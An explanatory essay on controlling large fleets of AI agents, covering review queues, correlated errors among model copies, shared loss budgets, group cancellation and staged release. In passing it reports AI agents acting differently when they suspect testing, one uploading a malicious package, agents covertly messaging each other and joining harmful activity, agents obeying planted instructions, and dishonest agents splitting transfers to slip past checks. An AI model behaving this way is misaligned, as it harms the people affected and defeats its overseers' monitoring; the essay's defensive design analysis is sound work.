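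A related difficulty is that recent AI models often suspect they are being tested. The model that uploaded a malicious package to PyPI had convinced itself that the real internet was part of a simulation. If a firm rehearses an agent's whole task on a copy, the agent may act differently there than it would in live work. Rehearsing a single frozen command is safer because the agent has already made its choice, unless the command starts another AI agent, which will make its own choices.

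### Asking several models

Software also makes it easy to have several reviewers check the same action. If two AI reviewers each miss 10 per cent of harmful actions, and their mistakes are independent, only 1 per cent of harmful actions will get past both.

The two reviewers' mistakes are unlikely to be that independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. If the reviewers' misses were as closely related, about 8 per cent of harmful actions would get past both of them, and the second reviewer would add very little.

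Forecasting may exaggerate the problem, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong at once. But the study gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, so surprise probably doesn't explain all of it. The three models also don't represent the current generation.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers many more models and finds that they often give the same wrong answer. Models from the same developer or with the same basic design agreed on errors more often, and two related models from Meta agreed 97 per cent of the time when both were wrong. More accurate models also tended to share more errors, so replacing both reviewers with better ones may reduce their mistakes without making them much more independent.

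The shop should at least choose a reviewer from a different developer than its agent's, but it will probably gain more by giving its reviewers different evidence. One model could read the manager's request and the command, another could read only the rehearsal's results, and an ordinary program could count how many paying customers the command would remove. For the £80,000 payment, the clerk would still need to call the supplier, however many models had read the same fraudulent email.

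## Many copies acting at once

A clerk can check an £80,000 payment with one telephone call, but a firm that runs a thousand copies of its agent may have thousands of held actions a day, which is too many to check by telephone.

Trident doesn't pose this problem, because an order to fire normally covers at most what one submarine carries. The UK government's 2015 defence review put that at 40 warheads and no more than eight operational missiles, and since 2021 the government has published no newer figures. The Defence Secretary told Parliament that the government had decided in a 2010 review to cut the load from 48 warheads (Parallel Parliament, 2015).

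The submarine's load of missiles and warheads limits how much damage one order can do, and would even if the submarine could fire at a minute's notice. Britain therefore controls the size of a possible strike separately from its timing, whereas a holding period for AI agents controls only when they act.

Nothing comparable limits the number of agents, since a firm can start another copy whenever it can pay for the computing. In 2026 OpenAI set around 10,000 agents, all using one unreleased model, to work on a famous problem about fluid flow. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that they solved it within 88 hours. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company put the cost in the "millions of dollars". A large company could afford as many agents to handle its payments and email.

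### Late, but no fewer

Suppose the online shop now runs 1,000 copies of its agent, each managing a few product lines. Each copy proposes six actions a day that the shop holds for two days. None of these actions run on the first two days. From the third day on, 6,000 run every day, the same number as without the delay.

Over a working year of 250 days, the shop carries out 1,488,000 of these actions instead of 1,500,000. If one in 1,000 is harmful and nobody checks the queue, six harmful actions still take effect every day, each two days late.

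### How many people the queue needs

A result called Little's law gives the length of the queue:

items waiting = arrival rate × average waiting time

*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a short proof of the law. If N items pass through a queue in time T and spend a total time A waiting, the average number waiting is A/T, the arrival rate is N/T and the average wait is A/N. The average number waiting therefore equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait. The law holds even if nobody serves the items, so it covers a queue of held actions that no one reads.

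The shop's agents propose 6,000 actions a day that are each held for two days, so 12,000 are waiting at any time. If a reviewer needs five minutes per action, each day's 6,000 take 500 hours to review, which requires about 63 people working eight-hour days.

The length of the wait has no effect on this workload. A week's wait would put 42,000 actions in the queue and still require 63 reviewers. Ten reviewers could read only 960 actions a day. Each day, the other 5,040 would have to run unread, lapse unread or join a growing backlog.

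The shop can reduce the work in several ways:

| What the shop does | Left to review each day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews everything | 6,000 actions | 63 |
| Holds only one action in ten | 600 actions | 7 |
| Groups 20 similar actions and spends ten minutes on each group | 300 groups | 7 |
| Lets an automatic filter choose what people read | About 515 actions | 6 |

Holding fewer actions is the best first step, provided the shop can undo the ones it no longer holds. Grouping works for similar actions, such as 20 price changes from one instruction, but a reviewer may overlook one that differs from the rest.

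The last row uses the error rates of the fast filter in Anthropic's coding agent, though the shop's filter could have quite different rates. At the rates of Anthropic's filter, a harmful action would get past the shop's filter every two or three days.

Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, argues that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents and that governments should outlaw large swarms. He is probably right that nobody can follow everything a thousand agents do. But a reviewer only has to check the actions that are held, and if a thousand agents each proposed one a month, one person could review them all in less than three hours a day.

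### When every agent asks at once

An average arrival rate can hide sudden bursts of requests. Waymo's driverless taxis produced such a burst in December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before going ahead. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. So many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

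The check was a sensible precaution that had worked in smaller power cuts. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to release particular cars first. That is difficult if the system handles each request separately.

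The shop's 63 reviewers would cope badly with a similar burst. Together they can work 504 hours a day, and their usual load takes 500. If a supplier's price rise led every agent to propose one extra action on the same morning, the reviewers would have 83 more hours of work. With only four spare hours a day, they would need about 21 working days to clear the backlog, far longer than the two-day wait. The shop needs spare reviewers, or a rule that sends requests with the same cause to one person.

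### Mistakes that copies share

Copies of one model may all make the same mistake on the same day. A firm with a thousand clerks can plan for a fairly steady number of mistakes, because the clerks will make different ones on different days.

Suppose each of the shop's 1,000 copies has a one-in-1,000 chance of making a bad deletion on any given day, and staff can repair five bad deletions a day. The shop should expect an average of one a day. If the copies make their mistakes independently, there will be more than five on only about one day in 1,700. If they all make mistakes together, the average is still one a day, but there will be 1,000 on about one day in 1,000 and none on the rest, so staff would be overwhelmed when it happened.

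Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, measured where, using the card game Hanabi, in which players depend on one another's hints. They had language models read the opening rounds of 250 games and infer which of two hinting conventions each player used. These are the results for players about whom the models had some evidence:

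| | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One copy is wrong | 32% | 11% |
| Three copies are all wrong | 16% | 9% |
| Three copies would all be wrong if their errors were independent | 3.4% | 0.15% |

The better model made about a third as many mistakes, but its copies made most of them together. When one Opus 5.5 answer was wrong, three other answers from the same model were also wrong 78 per cent of the time. At its highest effort setting, Opus 5.5 wrote 13 times as much text per answer but was no more accurate about these players.

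Inferring a card player's habits is very different from managing a shop's records, and much of the overlap in errors arose because some players were hard for any model to read. People also tend to fail on the same hard cases. In three sets of human judgements that Beaumaster and Schrater examined, three people were all wrong between 2.7 and 39 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

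A formula shows how little extra copies may add. If the errors of any two answers have a correlation of ρ, averaging n answers is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough estimates of unknown quantities. Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 answers were worth only about 1.1 independent ones. A million answers would still be worth about 1.1, because the equivalent number of independent answers can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) derives a similar ceiling and concludes that varying the agents' instructions can't remove an error they all share.

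Voting among different models may not solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

Shared errors can be less or more harmful than independent ones, depending on how the agents are used. Suppose two agents each make a mistake 20 per cent of the time. If a job fails when either agent is wrong, 36 per cent of jobs fail when errors are independent and only 20 per cent when they are fully shared. But if one agent checks the other's work, a job fails only when both are wrong, so the failure rate is 4 per cent with independent errors and 20 per cent with fully shared ones. The second case applies to a firm that has copies of its agent check one another.

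Letting agents discuss a problem doesn't guarantee that they will fix it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) analysed 3,211 failed runs by groups of agents and attributes them less to isolated first mistakes than to failures to correct mistakes, check work and reach agreement. Agents may also communicate when they are not supposed to. Shivam (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to work independently in cybersecurity tests, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined in the same harmful activity.

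### Small actions that add up

The shop lets its agents refund up to £50 without a wait, because a mistaken £40 refund does little harm. But if each of the 1,000 copies approves six £40 refunds in a day, the shop pays out £240,000, and none of the refunds enters the queue because each is under the limit. A misleading post about a faulty kettle could cause this if all the copies read and believed it.

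Lowering the threshold to £30 would hold these refunds, but it would bring back the 6,000 reviews a day, and agents could still pay out large sums in £29 refunds. The shop needs a shared limit on the running total refunded by all the copies. With a limit of £20,000 a day, the first 500 refunds of £40 would go out immediately and the next would wait for a person to look at the pattern.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested this idea in a simulation in *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026). Fifty purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, and the company was willing to risk $250,000 in total over a trading day. Then an alert about rising prices made every agent much more likely to buy.

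Every order passed its individual check, yet the company exceeded its limit in all 300 runs, reaching 2.4 times the limit on average. The same checks had been safe with ten agents, but with 1,000 the company reached 48 times its limit. These multiples depend on the invented set-up, but the underlying problem doesn't, because a check on one purchase doesn't account for how many others are going through.

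The shared budget in the simulation works like this:

1. An agent proposes a purchase.
2. A program outside the agent's control estimates the loss that the company probably couldn't recover if the purchase went wrong. In the main test this was 52 per cent of the price.
3. The program adds that amount to the running total for the agent, its team and the company.
4. If any of the totals would go over its limit, the program refuses the purchase. Otherwise it reserves the amount before the purchase runs.

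The company stayed within its limit in every run, regardless of the number of agents. The budget also held when dishonest agents split a $1.5 million transfer into small pieces. The individual checks let the full amount through, but the budget stopped the transfers at $459,000.

Reserving the amount beforehand is essential. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tried an automatic cut-off that stopped all the agents once losses reached the limit. Losses ended at 1.03 times the limit when loss data arrived instantly, but at 2.2 times when it arrived late.

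The budget allowed only 14 per cent of the purchases in the burst, and once the money was used up, ordinary orders had to wait for the next day's budget. One badly behaved team could also use up everyone's share. When the researchers capped that team at 60 per cent of the total, the share of work that an innocent team completed rose from 48 to 89 per cent.

A more serious weakness is that the program has to estimate losses correctly. In one test, the alert also reduced the share of each purchase that the company could recover, from 75 per cent to 25 per cent. The budget still used the old estimate, so real losses went over the limit in 59 per cent of runs while the budget's own total stayed under it. The shop would have the same problem if it could recover one refund from a fraudster but not a thousand on the same afternoon. It should set the limit well below the loss it could bear.

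### One cancellation for the whole group

If the billing colleague finds paying subscribers in one agent's deletion list, the other 999 agents may be preparing lists with similar errors. Cancelling one command would leave the rest in the queue, so her cancellation should freeze every similar action, including new ones. The futures exchange's pause in 2010 likewise stopped trading for everyone.

The shop has to decide in advance which actions count as similar. Grouping them by tool is too broad, because one wrong email would freeze every email. Grouping them by wording is too narrow, because each agent may phrase its command differently. A better test is whether the actions have the same cause, such as one instruction from a manager or one document that all the agents read.

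Mohammadi and Bindschaedler found evidence for this in public records of agent tests. They studied 35 malicious instructions that testers had planted in shared material, each of which reached at least 20 agents working on different tasks. On average, 84 per cent of the agents reached by an instruction then took the same kind of outside action. The shop's queue should therefore store what each agent had read before it proposed an action, so that a reviewer can freeze every action that came from one bad email.

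Copies can make review easier, because a shared mistake appears many times in the queue. Suppose 1,200 of the 12,000 waiting actions have the same fault. A reviewer who reads 30 actions chosen at random has a 96 per cent chance of seeing at least one of them. This takes her two and a half hours, compared with 1,000 hours for the whole queue. If she recognises the fault only half the time, her chance of finding it is still 79 per cent. One cancellation can then stop all 1,200. Reading a sample will not find a mistake that only one agent has made, so the shop should still review its most dangerous actions individually.

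The two-day wait helps even though it doesn't reduce the total. When the reviewer finds the fault, every faulty action from the past two days is still in the queue, and she can freeze them all. Without the wait, she could freeze only the ones that hadn't been proposed yet.

A mistaken freeze could stop a lot of legitimate work, and a fraudster might try to trigger one. The shop should let any reviewer start a freeze but require a manager to confirm or lift it within a few hours.

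### Letting ten go first

Staged release means running a few of many similar actions first and watching the result before releasing the rest. It works best against mistakes that copies share.

Suppose 1,000 shops use the same agent, and each has approved the deletion of old customer records. In 300 of the shops, the agent is about to delete the records of paying subscribers because it overlooked the separate payments table. If all the deletions run at once, all 300 shops lose those records.

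The agent's supplier could instead choose ten shops at random and release only their deletions. On average, three of the ten would be harmful. Locked-out subscribers would complain within a day, and the supplier would stop the other 990 deletions. There is about a 3 per cent chance that none of the ten shops has subscriptions, in which case the supplier would notice nothing and release the rest. Across both outcomes, the average number of harmful deletions falls from 300 to about 11.

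This assumes that someone reports every harmful deletion before the next stage. If each has only a 50% chance of being reported in time, the average rises to about 60, so the supplier should tell the ten shops what to look for rather than just wait for complaints.

Ten is too few for rarer faults, but the supplier can add a stage of 100 before releasing the last 890:

| Faulty deletions among the 1,000 | Chance that the first 10 include one | Chance that the first 110 include one |
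|---|---|---|
| 300 | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 69% |
| 1 | 1% | 11% |

If each stage lasts a day, the last 890 deletions run after two days. That is no longer than the shop's ordinary holding period, and by then the supplier has seen 110 real results. Rehearsing on a copy of the database wouldn't give the supplier the same information, because the deletions wouldn't affect customers, who would then have nothing to complain about.

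The first ten have to be typical of the rest, because if the supplier picks ten small shops with simple databases, it may miss problems that would affect the others. The supplier also exposes those ten to a risk that it spares everyone else, so it should keep a copy of their deleted records. Staged release is unsuitable if even one bad action would be a disaster, or if the harm takes months to appear.

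Cloudflare, whose network delivers and protects many websites, began releasing changes to its own settings in stages after two worldwide outages in late 2025. The failure was similar, although no AI agents were involved. According to InfoQ (2026), changes meant to improve security or detect automated traffic spread faulty settings to hundreds of data centres within seconds. One outage affected roughly 28 per cent of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes.

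Cloudflare's remedy was to release such changes in phases, with checks at each stage and an automatic return to the old settings if something went wrong. Cloudflare says the completed system would have prevented both outages. This is the company's own judgement, made in hindsight, but it is plausible because the rapid rollout left no time to notice a problem.

### Correcting every copy

A firm that discovers a common mistake among 1,000 clerks has to retrain all of them, and some will forget. If the agent's supplier finds the fault in the first ten deletions, it can add a check of the payments table and give the corrected version to all 1,000 shops. The copies should then avoid that mistake in the 990 deletions still waiting and in any later ones.

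Waymo did something similar after the power cut. It began sending an update to its whole fleet, including cars that had been nowhere near the trouble. The update gives the cars more information about outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It may also reduce confirmation requests in the next power cut, which would shorten the queue without more staff.

But a correction also changes every copy at once, and Cloudflare's faulty settings were meant as improvements too. If the new check of the payments table mistakenly treated every customer as a subscriber, no shop could delete anything. If it misread the table in other ways, it might cause new bad deletions. The supplier should freeze the old version everywhere immediately, since stopping deletions does little harm, and then release the corrected version to ten shops before the rest.
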